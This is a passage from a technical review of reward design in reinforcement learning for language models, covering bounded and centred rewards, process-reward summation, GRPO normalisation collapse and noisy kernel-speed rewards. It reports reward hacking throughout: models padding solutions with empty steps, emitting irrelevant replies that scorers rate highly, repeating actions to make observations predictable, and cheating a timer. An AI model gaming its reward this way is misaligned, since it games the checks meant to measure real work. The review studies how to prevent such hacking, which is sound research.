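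Here $r$ is the reward model's score for the new answer, and the $r_{\text{ref}}^{(m)}$ are its scores for $M$ answers that the starting model gave to the same prompt. With one reference answer, a new answer with the same score earns 0.5, one that scores a point higher earns 0.73, and one that scores ten points higher earns 0.99995. The sigmoid of the difference between two scores is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the new answer is better, which explains the name. Subtracting the reference score, called centring, starts training where the sigmoid is steepest. Fu and colleagues used ten reference answers by default, but one worked about as well.

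In their most direct test of a bound, they capped the reward $r$ without otherwise changing its formula, replacing it with, for example, $\min(r, 5)$. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open language model, with PPO for two passes through the data. A lower cap reduced the reward model's scores but raised the win rate, the share of test prompts on which another language model preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

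Raising the weight on the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect, so the ceiling may have helped only by limiting how far training could push the policy. PAR also strengthens the KL penalty indirectly. The sigmoid's slope is never above 0.25, so an extra point of raw score adds at most a quarter of a point to the reward, while the penalty for moving away from the reference model stays the same. Three points above the reference score, the slope is only 0.045, which makes the KL penalty about 22 times as strong relative to a gain in raw score as it would be without the sigmoid.

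### Bounded rewards that failed

The next table compares six ways of turning the same reward model's score into a reward for PPO. The win rates are from the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark after one pass through the data and are corrected for answer length. The starting model scores 50% by definition.

| Reward | Limits | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unshaped score | none | 0.1% |
| Score standardised by its running mean and standard deviation | none | 0.03% |
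| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | a moving band | 0.0% |
| Logarithm of the sigmoid of a centred score | upper limit only | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 0 and 1 | 67.0% |
| PAR | 0 and 1 | 70.8% |

Clipping the reward to a moving band failed completely, and the model's answers became more than three times as long as the starting model's. The clipped reward is bounded at any moment, but the bounds move with the average score. If the average rises from 1 to 6 and the standard deviation stays at 1, the permitted range moves from 0–2 to 5–7. The policy can therefore keep raising its reward, and the critic's targets keep rising too, which may be why the method failed.

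Fu and colleagues also tried a sigmoid that stays between 0 and 1 but is steepest three points above the reference score. Its slope at the start of training is about 0.0004, compared with 0.25 for PAR. The policy improved slowly at first, and reward hacking followed later in training. A sigmoid of the raw, uncentred score also did much worse than PAR. Both formulas are bounded and strictly monotone, so these two properties alone cannot explain PAR's success.

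The experiments do not fully separate the effect of bounding the reward from the effect of centring it, because none of the other methods compared subtracts the reference score and leaves the result uncapped. If such a method had done as well as PAR, centring would explain PAR's performance.

The reward model's errors provide better support for a reward that levels off. The judge's win rate tracked the model's estimated probability that an answer was better until that estimate reached about 0.8, but tracked it less closely above that. Under PAR, raising the estimate from 0.8 to 1 adds only 0.2 to the reward, so the policy has little to gain in the range where the estimate is least reliable. In a second pass through the data, the win rate fell with min-max rescaling but held steady with PAR.

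### Where the bound made little difference

Fu and colleagues then compared PAR with the unshaped score on another dialogue dataset, using four base models. With PPO and the unshaped score, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero after about 2,600 steps, and Llama3.1-8B also collapsed. Both models stayed stable with PAR. A language model judged the answers. Two of the paper's authors also judged 200 comparisons from one PAR run, and the policy's win rates in their judgments, 70.0% and 71.5%, were close to the 68.5% from the language model.

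Qwen3-4B-Base did not collapse under PPO even with the unshaped score. Fu and colleagues suggest that earlier training on reasoning made the model less sensitive to the reward formula, but they did not test this explanation.

PAR also mattered less under GRPO, where none of the four models collapsed. With the unshaped score, Llama3.1-8B's win rate fell from about 68% to 52%, while with PAR it ended near 62%. Qwen3-4B-Base finished slightly higher without PAR, at 84% against 81%. PAR's smaller effect here supports the idea that a bound helps mainly by protecting the critic, since GRPO has no critic and rescales the rewards anyway.

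Even under PPO, PAR had a limited effect on the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit was that the policy stayed good for longer, so training for too long harmed it less.

### What the variance theorem proves

Fu and colleagues explain the critic's stability with a theorem about the return $G_t$. If every per-token reward is less than 1 in size and the discount $\gamma$ is below 1, then

$$\operatorname{Var}[G_t] \le \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

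They trained with $\gamma = 0.999$, so the theorem limits the variance to one million, which allows a standard deviation of 1,000 for a reward between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 1$, the usual choice for language models, the theorem gives no limit. It is therefore too weak to explain the steadier critic they observed.

The assumption about per-token rewards is also not strictly true. In their set-up, each token's reward includes the KL term

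$$-\eta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $\eta$ is the penalty weight, $x$ the prompt and $y_t$ the token. The logarithm has no limit, so no fixed positive $\eta$ keeps the term below 1 for every possible policy. Fu and colleagues require $\eta$ to be "sufficiently small". With their value of 0.005, the logarithm would have to exceed 200 before the term alone reached 1, so this gap is unlikely to matter in practice.

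PAR gives its reward once, at the last token, and keeps it between 0 and 1, which allows a much tighter limit on the return's variance. A quantity in that range has a variance of at most 0.25, so the shaped reward adds at most that much, whatever the discount. The KL terms add their own variance. But the limit of 0.25 also holds for the shifted sigmoid, which led to reward hacking, so low variance is not enough to prevent it.

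### Capping the total of step scores

Bounded rewards can still add up to a large total when the policy receives one after every step, as in Erata and colleagues' model of splitting. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* when they used a process reward model, a learned model that scores each solution step between 0 and 1 according to whether the reasoning is correct so far. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with PPO, using a reward of 5 for a correct final answer plus the sum of the step scores.

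The model learned to add steps that did not help solve the problem. One output opened with generic steps such as "Find known numbers", which scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps, each a single word or an emoji, scored between 0.12 and 0.20, and the whole output had a return of about 146. At an average of 0.15 per step, 33 empty steps are worth as much as a correct answer. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 24.9% before training and 30.6% after training with a reward for correct answers alone. With the step scores added to the reward, accuracy was 11.2% after one pass through the data.

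Fu and colleagues' ceiling would have been useless here, because every score was already below 1. Gao and colleagues instead tried two ways to limit the total. Their Clip method subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score $r_k$ and removes anything positive:

$$r_k^{\text{Clip}} = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0).$$

A good step then earns nothing and a bad step costs something, so adding steps can never raise the total. Their Delta method pays the difference between neighbouring scores. For a solution with $K$ steps,

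$$r_k^{\text{Delta}} = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & k < K-1 \\ r_{K-1} & k = K-1 \\ 0 & k = K. \end{cases}$$

When these rewards are summed, every score after the first is either added once and subtracted once or doesn't appear at all, so the total is always $r_1$. This is called a telescoping sum. The table shows both methods applied to the scores from Gao and colleagues' example, treating the output as five ordinary steps followed by three empty ones, with $\eta = 0.5$ as an illustration.

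| Step | Score | Clip | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 6 (empty) | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.08 |
| 7 (empty) | 0.12 | −0.38 | 0.12 |
| 8 (empty) | 0.13 | −0.37 | 0 |
| Total | 5.23 | −1.05 | 0.98 |
| Total without the empty steps | 4.78 | 0 | 0.98 |

The empty steps raise the sum of the scores, lower the Clip total and leave the Delta total unchanged.

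Delta still leaves a small incentive to add steps, because PPO weights each step by the return from that step onward. This return is $5c$ for the last step and $r_k + 5c$ for every earlier step, where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An empty step that scores 0.20 and does not affect the answer therefore earns slightly more than finishing at that point. Applying Clip first changes the 0.20 to −0.30, so finishing earns more.

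Combining Clip and Delta gave the highest accuracy, 31.4%, compared with 30.3% for Clip alone, 30.7% for Delta alone and 30.6% for rewarding only correct answers. Across six models, adding the combined step rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.9 points when the model always chose its most probable token, and by between +0.4 and +1.8 points when it sampled. Limiting the total thus removed the damage, but the step rewards then contributed little to accuracy.

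Standardising the step scores instead of bounding their total only delayed the failure. Accuracy fell from 29.7% after two passes through the data to 12.4% after five.

### Later versions of the same idea

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao et al., 2025) replaced the sum of step scores with a minimum. The return at each solution step is the lowest score from that step on, or zero once the worst step has passed, so its range does not grow with the number of steps. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on summed scores collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, its average over five mathematics benchmarks was about 30%, compared with 39.5% before training. With the minimum, training remained stable for 200 steps and the average reached 49.3%.

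The minimum also changes which steps receive credit, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the smaller range. The method did not stop reward hacking permanently either. When learned scores were the only reward, hacking appeared at training step 270. The model wrote irrelevant replies such as "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all, and the reward model scored them highly. Cheng and colleagues reduced the problem by checking final answers on a tenth of the training problems, which raised the average to 53.3%. The bound limited how much the policy could gain by adding steps, but only an outside check could correct the errors in the learned scores.

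Checking answers did not fully protect training either. In a run with doubled step rewards, training collapsed within five updates after the model began producing long, repetitive solutions that the checker accepted as correct.

In *Cliff* (2026), each token in a correct answer receives a credit of $A - b$, and each token before the first mistake in a wrong answer receives $\lambda A - b$. Lengthening the correct opening of a wrong answer therefore adds no credit if $\lambda A \le b$. Since $b$ was only about 0.05 in practice, $\lambda$ had to be very small, and the main experiments set it to zero. But the paper points out that a longer opening is a problem only if it consists of padding. If the model reasons further before its mistake, the extra credit is deserved, and only the judge that locates the mistake can distinguish this from padding.

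Clipping individual differences can undo the protection that telescoping provides. *SWE-MILE* (2026) rewards software agents for changes in a progress score based on test results, and clips large changes in either direction. Suppose the limits are −0.2 and 0.2. An agent that lowers its progress by 0.6 in one step loses only 0.2 in reward. If it then repairs the damage in three steps of 0.2, it gains 0.6, so it ends with a total reward of 0.4 and no net progress.

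*Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how often agents benefited from a similar gap. In three training runs on household tasks (57,600 attempts), clipping created excess credit equal to 1.1% to 1.4% of all positive credit. On average, clipping removed slightly more credit than it added, so these agents had not learned to exploit the gap.

### A bounded total that still caused collapse

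Gao and colleagues used a learned model to score steps. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, computed step rewards with a fixed rule and also bounded their total. The agents were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 or 8 billion parameters. Most of the experiments used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent has up to 50 steps to complete a household task. Agents received a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure.

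At each step, the agent also predicted features of what it would observe next, such as its location. A rule compared the prediction with the actual observation and gave it a score $\Phi_t$ between 0 and 1. The agent then received the change in this score, multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$ of 0.1:

$$r_t = \lambda(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}), \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = \lambda(\Phi_T - \Phi_0).$$

Since the sum telescopes, the prediction reward could change an attempt's total by at most 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success.

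Yet all eleven runs that kept this reward under GRPO's usual normalisation collapsed, across three model sizes and two environments. On ALFWorld, the agents' predictions became perfect while their success rate fell to about zero. Wang replayed twelve games with a collapsed agent and twelve with a healthy one. The collapsed agent visited 1.25 locations per game, compared with 4.6 for the healthy agent, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21%. An agent that repeats itself can easily predict what it will see. Wang's title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that tries to avoid surprise doesn't stay in a dark room.

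### Why the coefficient cancels

The cause lies in groups where every attempt fails. Let $C$ be the task reward that all the attempts share, and let $s_i = \Phi_T - \Phi_0$ be the total change in prediction score for attempt $i$. The attempt's return is $R_i = C + \lambda s_i$. GRPO's normalisation removes any common shift and scale, here $C$ and $\lambda$, so the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda(s_i - \bar{s})}{\lambda\sigma_s + \epsilon} \approx \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s},$$

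where $\bar{s}$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $s_i$, and $\epsilon$ is the small constant in GRPO's denominator. The coefficient $\lambda$ cancels as long as $\lambda\sigma_s$ is much larger than $\epsilon$, which was one millionth in Wang's code.

The prediction reward determines the whole update when every attempt fails, but is negligible when an attempt succeeds. Suppose four failed attempts have $s$ values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether $\lambda$ is 0.1 or 0.001. If the first attempt had succeeded and earned 10, the standard deviation of the rewards would have been about 4.3. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the second and third attempts' advantages would then have differed by 0.005 instead of 0.89.

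Groups in which every attempt fails push the policy towards predictable behaviour, which leads to fewer successes and more such groups. In the two runs where Wang tracked the share of these groups, it reached 100% as the success rate fell to zero, leaving no successful attempts to learn from.

*Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the same cancellation removes a bonus the designer wants if the bonus multiplies the reward of every correct answer in a group by the same factor.

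### Step pooling and the coefficient sweep

The bound on an attempt's total gave no protection, partly because Wang's code treated every step as a separate sample instead of normalising totals. It computed one mean and standard deviation over all the steps in a group. Four attempts of up to 50 steps each give up to 200 values. The limit on GRPO's advantages, $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$, is 1.5 for four values but about 14 for 200. Wang measured advantages with magnitudes between 5 and 9, which would have been impossible if the code had compared only four totals.

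To test whether the coefficient mattered, Wang repeated the experiment with three values of $\lambda$:

| $\lambda$ | Typical size of the largest advantages | Success rate at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.3 | 1.0% |
| 0.03 | 9.1 | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 7.2 | 1.0% |

A tenfold change in the coefficient made no clear difference, as expected from the derivation. But the agents also received a penalty of 0.1 for each invalid action. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a single invalid action outweighed any possible change in the prediction reward, so the penalty may have produced most of the variation in that run, in which case the advantages would not have depended on $\lambda$ either. Wang acknowledges that the sweep cannot separate the two explanations, and did not record how much each term contributed to the variation. The stronger evidence comes from runs with the same penalty and no prediction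 reward, none of which collapsed.

### Removing the division

The next table gives the success rate of the 4-billion-parameter model over 140 ALFWorld games after training.

| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO without the prediction reward, three runs | 40.7% to 48.6% |
| GRPO with the prediction reward, two runs | 0.7% and 0.0% |
| The same, leaving out groups in which every attempt failed | 40.7% |
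| The same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.9% |
| No division and no prediction reward | 57.9% |

Removing the division prevented the collapse without changing the reward. Even then, the agent did at least as well without the prediction reward. Leaving out groups in which every attempt failed also prevented the collapse, which supports the derivation.

Agents trained with PPO or RLOO on the same prediction reward also survived. The RLOO run nearly repeats the run without division, because *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* proves that subtracting the group mean gives RLOO's advantages multiplied by a constant. The survival of the agent trained with REINFORCE++ is more informative, because that method divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. The danger therefore seems to come from dividing by the standard deviation within a single group.

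This reverses the pattern in Fu and colleagues' experiments, where PPO collapsed and GRPO did not. Their unshaped scores could grow large enough to disrupt PPO's critic, but GRPO rescaled them. Wang's prediction reward was too small to disrupt a critic, but GRPO enlarged it whenever the task reward did not vary. A cap on the reward addresses the disruption of the critic but does not stop GRPO from enlarging small rewards.

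Wang and colleagues proved in *RAGEN-2* that, for a given amount of noise, the minimum error in GRPO's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the variance of a prompt's rewards.

Amplified noise alone did not reproduce the collapse, however. When Wang replaced the prediction reward with random values of the same variance, success fell to 23.4% but never to zero. The agent could not influence the random values, so it had nothing to exploit. In another run, the agent earned a reward when its prediction score rose but lost nothing when the score fell. The sum of these rewards does not telescope and can grow with every step. Even so, success was 32.1%, far better than with the bounded version. Wang's theory does not fully explain why some rewards that an agent can influence cause collapse and others only slow learning.

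### Timing and limits

Reducing the coefficient to zero helped only if Wang did it early. With a slow schedule, performance began to fall while $\lambda$ was still about 0.068, and the agent did not recover even after the reward had almost disappeared. With a faster schedule, success at the end of training was 40.1%. Removing the division after an agent had collapsed did not help, because the agent no longer had successes to reinforce.

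*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a similar benefit from removing step rewards early. A video-editing agent trained with a constant weight on step rewards kept gathering evidence but often stopped before producing a result. After update 30, its step rewards rose while its reward for the finished task fell. Lowering the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem. An agent trained this way averaged 0.568 on three of the task types, compared with 0.559 for one trained on the final result alone.

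The collapse Wang reported also occurred on WebShop, a simulated online shop. On the easier version, the prediction reward cut the success rate from 60.4% to 1.0%, and removing the division restored it to 59.4%. The derivation for failed groups does not apply exactly to WebShop, because the task reward is a continuous score and groups with identical failures do not normally form. Wang's explanation is that the prediction reward can still dominate if the task scores within a group are close enough together.

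Rewarding changes in a score is not always harmful in these environments. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* used the same two environments with a different progress score, and the version whose total reward telescopes exactly performed best in one WebShop comparison.

Wang's study includes 74 training runs, three of them unfinished, but they all come from one author using one agent framework and mainly one family of models. Most variants had only a single run, and the ALFWorld runs used a quarter of the usual training budget. The repeated falls from above 40% to almost zero are too large to blame on chance, but differences of a few points between the methods that did not collapse could easily be noise. An error in the shared code could also have affected many of the runs.

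Wang published coded records of the predictions before the relevant runs finished, so readers can check that the theory was not fitted to the results afterward. Some predictions were wrong. For example, Wang expected the largest model to collapse last, but its success rate reached zero at step 65, and the 4-billion-parameter model's reached zero at step 85.

The reward cannot explain every collapse in the study. Wang also trained the 8-billion-parameter model to reproduce the correct predictions as text, without rewarding them, and two of three runs still ended with a success rate of zero.

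## Experiments with rewards for execution speed

A clock can measure a program's running time without a learned judge, but running time is an awkward reward. Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLPF* that it is meaningful only if the program is correct. Its scale also differs between tasks, so time saved on one task is not comparable to time saved on another.

Timings are also noisy. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) repeatedly timed unchanged programs on the machines that were training their model and ranked each timing against a fixed list of human solutions. A program's rank moved by 41 percentage points on average. The original tests took only 0.088 seconds on average, so a disturbance of a few hundredths of a second could change which of two programs seemed faster.

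Dividing the baseline's time by the new program's time gives a speedup with no unit, but it magnifies timing errors for fast programs. If the baseline takes 10 milliseconds and the clock can be wrong by 0.1 milliseconds either way, a program that takes 5 milliseconds has a measured speedup between 1.96 and 2.04. For a program that takes 0.2 milliseconds, the range is 33 to 100.

Many of the experiments train models to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). A common test is KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks written in the machine-learning library PyTorch. The model must write a faster version of each. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reached an average speedup of 3.12, but the median was 1.42 and the largest was 120. That one kernel adds 0.48 to the average. If a training method compares raw speedups across tasks, a few such tasks can dominate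 its updates.

### Controlling timing noise

Li and colleagues found that identical kernels gave widely varying times, so they built a more careful measurement routine. Each candidate runs alone on a GPU, because sharing one increases the variation even when the other work looks light. The routine runs the candidate and the reference in pairs, in random order, so that neither always benefits from a warm cache. It repeats this for 30 minutes, which gives between tens of thousands and a million pairs.

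The routine then divides the measured speedups into seven buckets and averages each one. If the variance between the averages exceeds 0.005, it discards the measurement. Otherwise the reward is the median of the seven averages, rounded toward 1 to two decimal places, so that 1.118 becomes 1.11 and 0.992 becomes 1.00. If the speedup is above 3, or more than twice the previous best, another GPU of the same type repeats the measurement. Li and colleagues accept the result only if the two measurements differ by less than 10%.

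The variance limit is the same for every speedup, which makes it lenient for ordinary kernels and strict for fast ones. A variance of 0.005 means a standard deviation of about 0.07, which is 7% of a speedup of 1 but only 0.07% of a speedup of 100. A measurement that barely passes also leaves an uncertainty of about 0.03 in the median, three times the rounding step. GRPO would amplify differences of that size in a nearly tied group. The routine also uses a lot of compute, since timing eight candidates takes four GPU-hours.

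Other teams put much less effort into each measurement. In *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*, Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari (2026) ran each candidate five times and subtracted half the coefficient of variation of its run times (their standard deviation divided by their mean) from its reward. A kernel with a coefficient of variation of 10% loses 0.05. The penalty is the same whether the times vary because the machine was busy or because the kernel itself is erratic, and it does not make the measured speedup more accurate.

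Chambon and colleagues moved timing to separate processors and corrected for gradual changes in their speed. The correction raised the rank correlation between old and fresh timings from 0.54 to 0.96. They also generated larger test inputs, which raised the 95th percentile of running times from 0.145 to 1.296 seconds, so a disturbance of a given length made up a much smaller share of the total. During training, they discarded samples more than 30 updates old, because processor speed might have changed since those samples were timed.

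In *Pearl*, Lamouri, Aouadj and colleagues (2025) trained a PPO agent, not a language model, to choose which transformations a compiler applies to a program. They stored every measured execution time and reused it in later training runs. This saves a great deal of computation and makes the reward repeatable, but a measurement error would also be repeated every time the agent made the same choice.

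### CUDA-L1's clip at 1.5

After measuring a speedup $r$, Li and colleagues transform it:

$$r_{\text{smooth}} = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma},\ -1.5,\ 1.5\right)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards. They introduced this step, among other measures, after their model learned to cheat the timer. The step is meant to stop any single high reward, legitimate or not, from dominating training.

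They chose 1.5 because they consider a speedup of 1.5 over PyTorch a significant improvement. But the clipped quantity is a number of standard deviations, so the speedup at which clipping begins depends on the mean and standard deviation of the rewards. It is 1.5 when the mean speedup is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.2, but 1.05 when they are 1.02 and 0.02, and 17 when they are 8 and 6. The moving band that failed in Fu and colleagues' PPO experiments also shifted with the rewards, although CUDA-L1 uses GRPO and so has no critic that rising targets could disrupt.

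The clip's effect depends on which rewards are used to calculate $\mu$ and $\sigma$, but Li and colleagues say only that they come from "the reward distribution". If they are calculated from a large collection of past rewards, one faulty reading hardly changes them, and the clip acts as an ordinary cap. If they are calculated from the group itself, the faulty reading inflates $\sigma$ and squeezes the other normalised rewards together before the clip applies. GRPO then normalises the group again. In the earlier group of seven correctly measured speedups and a faulty reading of 50, the clip lowers the faulty value from 2.65 to 1.5, and the second normalisation raises it back to 2.65.

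Speedups also determine which earlier kernels go into the model's prompt. Li and colleagues sort successful kernels into sets with similar speedups, and choose a set with average speedup $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{(s-\mu_s)/\tau}$, where $\mu_s$ is the mean over all sets and $\tau$ controls how strongly the choice favours fast kernels. Subtracting $\mu_s$ does not change the probabilities, because it multiplies every set's weight by the same factor, although they write that it keeps large scores from dominating. With $\tau = 1$, a set whose average speedup is 10 higher than another's is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen. Taking the logarithm of $s$ or capping it would reduce this imbalance.

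Li and colleagues did not train a version without the clip. They compared their method with plain GRPO, which leaves the earlier kernels out of the prompt. The average speedup was 3.12 with their method and 2.41 with plain GRPO, but this comparison tests the prompt and provides no evidence about the reward.

### Ratios and logarithms

In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) rewarded speedup without a cap. A correct kernel scores 0.3 plus its speedup, and a wrong one scores 0. They chose these weights after trials on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Mahmud and colleagues instead took the base-2 logarithm of the speedup and clipped it between −0.5 and 4, which correspond to speedups of 0.71 and 16. They reasoned that this would stabilise training and keep extreme results from dominating the reward.

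| Speedup of a correct kernel | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 16 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin: 0.3 plus the speedup | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 16.3 | 100.3 |
| Base-2 logarithm | −1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6.6 |
| Clipped logarithm | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Kevin's reward counts speedup only for correct kernels and does not cap it. Like any reward of this kind, it can favour a policy that writes fewer correct kernels but faster ones. This suits the test Baronio and colleagues used, in which they generated many kernels and kept the fastest. With 16 attempts of eight turns each, training raised the share of tasks with at least one correct kernel from 56% to 82%, and the average speedup of the best kernel from 0.53 to 1.10.

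The model could revise its kernel over four turns during training, and the reward for each turn was its own score plus the later scores, discounted by 0.4 per turn. As Baronio and colleagues intended, this gives credit to a failed attempt that leads to a good kernel. It also means that an extreme speedup measurement raises the rewards of earlier turns. If the first three kernels are wrong and the fourth gets a speedup of 100, the first turn earns $0.4^3 \times 100.3$, or about 6.4. The first of four correct kernels at the baseline's speed earns only 2.1. This can happen because the gate applies to each turn's score, while the turn's reward also includes later scores.

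A logarithmic reward suits step-by-step optimisation better than a ratio. If an agent like Pearl doubles a program's speed with one transformation and triples it with the next, the total speedup is 6. The logarithms of 2 and 3 add up to the logarithm of 6, but the ratios add up to 5. Splitting the same improvement into more steps therefore doesn't change the total logarithmic reward. The average logarithm is also the logarithm of the geometric mean speedup, a standard measure in this field, so a policy that maximises one maximises the other.

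The lower limit in Mahmud and colleagues' formula also allows the verified part of the reward to be higher for a wrong kernel than for a correct but slow one. A wrong kernel receives $-2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of tests it passes. A kernel that passes four tests out of five therefore receives −0.4, while a correct kernel that runs at half the baseline's speed receives −0.5, before any deduction for varying times. This may seldom matter when the baseline is sequential C code, which a GPU usually beats easily. It matters more for PyTorch tasks, where the untrained model's geometric mean speedup was only 0.53.

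The upper limit may also have affected training. On C programs, the trained model reached a geometric mean speedup of 11 when the best of five attempts was counted, so some of its kernels probably exceeded a speedup of 16, above which the clipped reward stops increasing. Mahmud and colleagues did not test the effect of either limit. They also added to the reward a score from a small network that predicts performance from features of the code, such as its memory-access pattern. That score has no fixed limits, so the total reward is unbounded despite the clip.

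### CUDA Agent's milestones

Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, did test one speed reward against another. They trained Seed1.6, a model with 230 billion parameters, on 6,000 kernel-writing tasks with PPO. The model worked as an agent that could compile, test and time its code before finishing. Dai and colleagues compared each kernel with PyTorch's ordinary eager mode and with torch.compile, which optimises PyTorch code automatically:

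$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the kernel is wrong} \\ 1 & \text{if it is correct} \\ 2 & \text{if it is also more than 5\% faster than eager mode} \\ 3 & \text{if it is more than 5\% faster than both} \end{cases}$$

The alternative reward was −1 for a wrong kernel and the raw speedup over torch.compile for a correct one. The table gives the results on KernelBench, including the variants in which Dai and colleagues kept the milestones but removed another part of the system. The speedups are geometric means over correct kernels.

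| Variant | Correct | Faster than eager | Faster than torch.compile | Speedup over eager | Speedup over torch.compile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 74.0% | 43.6% | 27.2% | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Full system, milestones | 98.8% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| Raw speedup as reward | 96.8% | 90.4% | 60.4% | 1.70 | 1.25 |
| No fine-tuning on successful attempts | 95.6% | 82.0% | 49.8% | 1.56 | 1.05 |
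| No pretraining of the critic | 98.6% | 85.0% | 50.9% | 1.49 | 1.00 |
| No agent loop | 77.1% | 43.5% | 14.1% | 0.89 | 0.69 |

Rewarding milestones instead of the raw speedup raised the number of kernels that beat torch.compile from 151 to 242 out of 250, while the number of correct kernels rose by only five. This is the clearest evidence among these studies that the form of a speed reward can greatly affect the final model.

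The milestones change the reward in several ways at once, so the experiment does not show which change was responsible. They bound the reward and also put every task on the same scale. If kernels for one task have speedups between 10 and 20, and those for another range from 0.9 to 1.1, the raw reward varies 50 times as much on the first task. With milestones, all the correct kernels for the first task earn 3, and only those for the second can earn different rewards. Dai and colleagues favour the common scale as the explanation, arguing that raw speedup produces outliers and a bias towards easy kernels.

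The milestones also match one of the test's main measures. The top reward requires a kernel to beat torch.compile by 5%, and the measure counts kernels that beat it by any amount, so training with this reward should raise that count. This cannot directly explain the rise in average speedup, because a kernel 1.06 times as fast as torch.compile earns the same reward of 3 as one that is ten times as fast. But a model trained to clear the threshold may learn general techniques, such as combining several operations into one kernel, that often clear it by a wide margin.

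The 5% margin also filters out small timing errors. Training models on a capped speedup, the logarithm of the speedup, and a speedup standardised within each task would help distinguish between these explanations, but Dai and colleagues report results for only the two rewards.

### Raw running time and ranks

Chambon and colleagues compared more reward formulas on competitive programming problems for which they had many human solutions. Their main measure, $p_\tau$, is the share of generated programs that are correct and rank in the fastest $\tau$ per cent of the human solutions. $p_{100}$ therefore measures correctness alone. The table shows results, in per cent, for Qwen 2.5 7B after 10,000 updates. Training included the added tests with large inputs in every row except the first.

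| Training reward | $p_{100}$ | $p_{50}$ | $p_{30}$ | $p_{10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, original tests | 43.5 | 18.0 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Correctness, added tests | 46.9 | 20.6 | 9.3 | 2.7 |
| Average running time, linear | 43.1 | 21.7 | 10.9 | 3.6 |
| Average running time, logarithmic | 42.5 | 21.2 | 11.1 | 3.5 |
| Continuous rank | 47.6 | 24.3 | 12.7 | 4.2 |
| Rank in a few steps | 47.1 | 27.5 | 15.5 | 4.9 |
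| Top 30% or not, wrong programs lower | 47.6 | 29.8 | 17.8 | 5.8 |
| Correct and in the top 30%, or nothing | 46.2 | 31.3 | 19.1 | 6.0 |
| Correct within 0.5 seconds per test | 47.3 | 29.4 | 17.5 | 5.5 |

Rewarding correct programs for a lower average running time helped only slightly and made fewer programs correct. The linear and logarithmic versions of this reward differed by 0.5 points in $p_{50}$, which is not a clear difference. Chambon and colleagues estimate that chance alone can shift one run's $p_{50}$ by up to 1.4 points in either direction, so a gap between two single runs should exceed about 2 points before it counts as real.

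Ranking each program against human solutions worked better. A rank is bounded, never improves when a program slows down, and adjusts to the difficulty of the problem. However, it amplifies noise when the human solutions have similar times, because a timing error $\delta$ changes a program's rank by about $F'(t)\,\delta$, where $F(t)$ is the share of human solutions that take less than time $t$. An error of 1 millisecond moves the rank by 10 percentage points when the human times are spread evenly between 80 and 90 milliseconds, but by only 0.05 percentage points when the range is 0.1 to 2.1 seconds.

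With better tests and a better timing service, a program's rank varied by about 3 points between repeated measurements, while strong and weak solutions differed by 47 points. Chambon and colleagues trained with the top-30% reward on problems whose human solutions had similar run times. After 5,000 updates, $p_{30}$ was 43.5% lower than with problems whose solution times were well spread.

The continuous rank did worse than a simple threshold, which they believe is because coarse steps filter out timing noise. Their results suggest another cause. In the continuous version, wrong programs earned −1 and correct ones earned between 0 and 1 according to rank. Narrowing the range for correct programs to between 0.5 and 1 lowered $p_{50}$ from 24.3 to 21.4. This change shrinks the differences due to speed and those due to noise by the same factor, so it cannot make the rank noisier relative to its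 signal, but it does make speed count for less relative to correctness. The threshold rewards may have done better partly because they gave speed more weight, by giving a correct program that was slightly too slow a much lower reward than one that was just fast enough.

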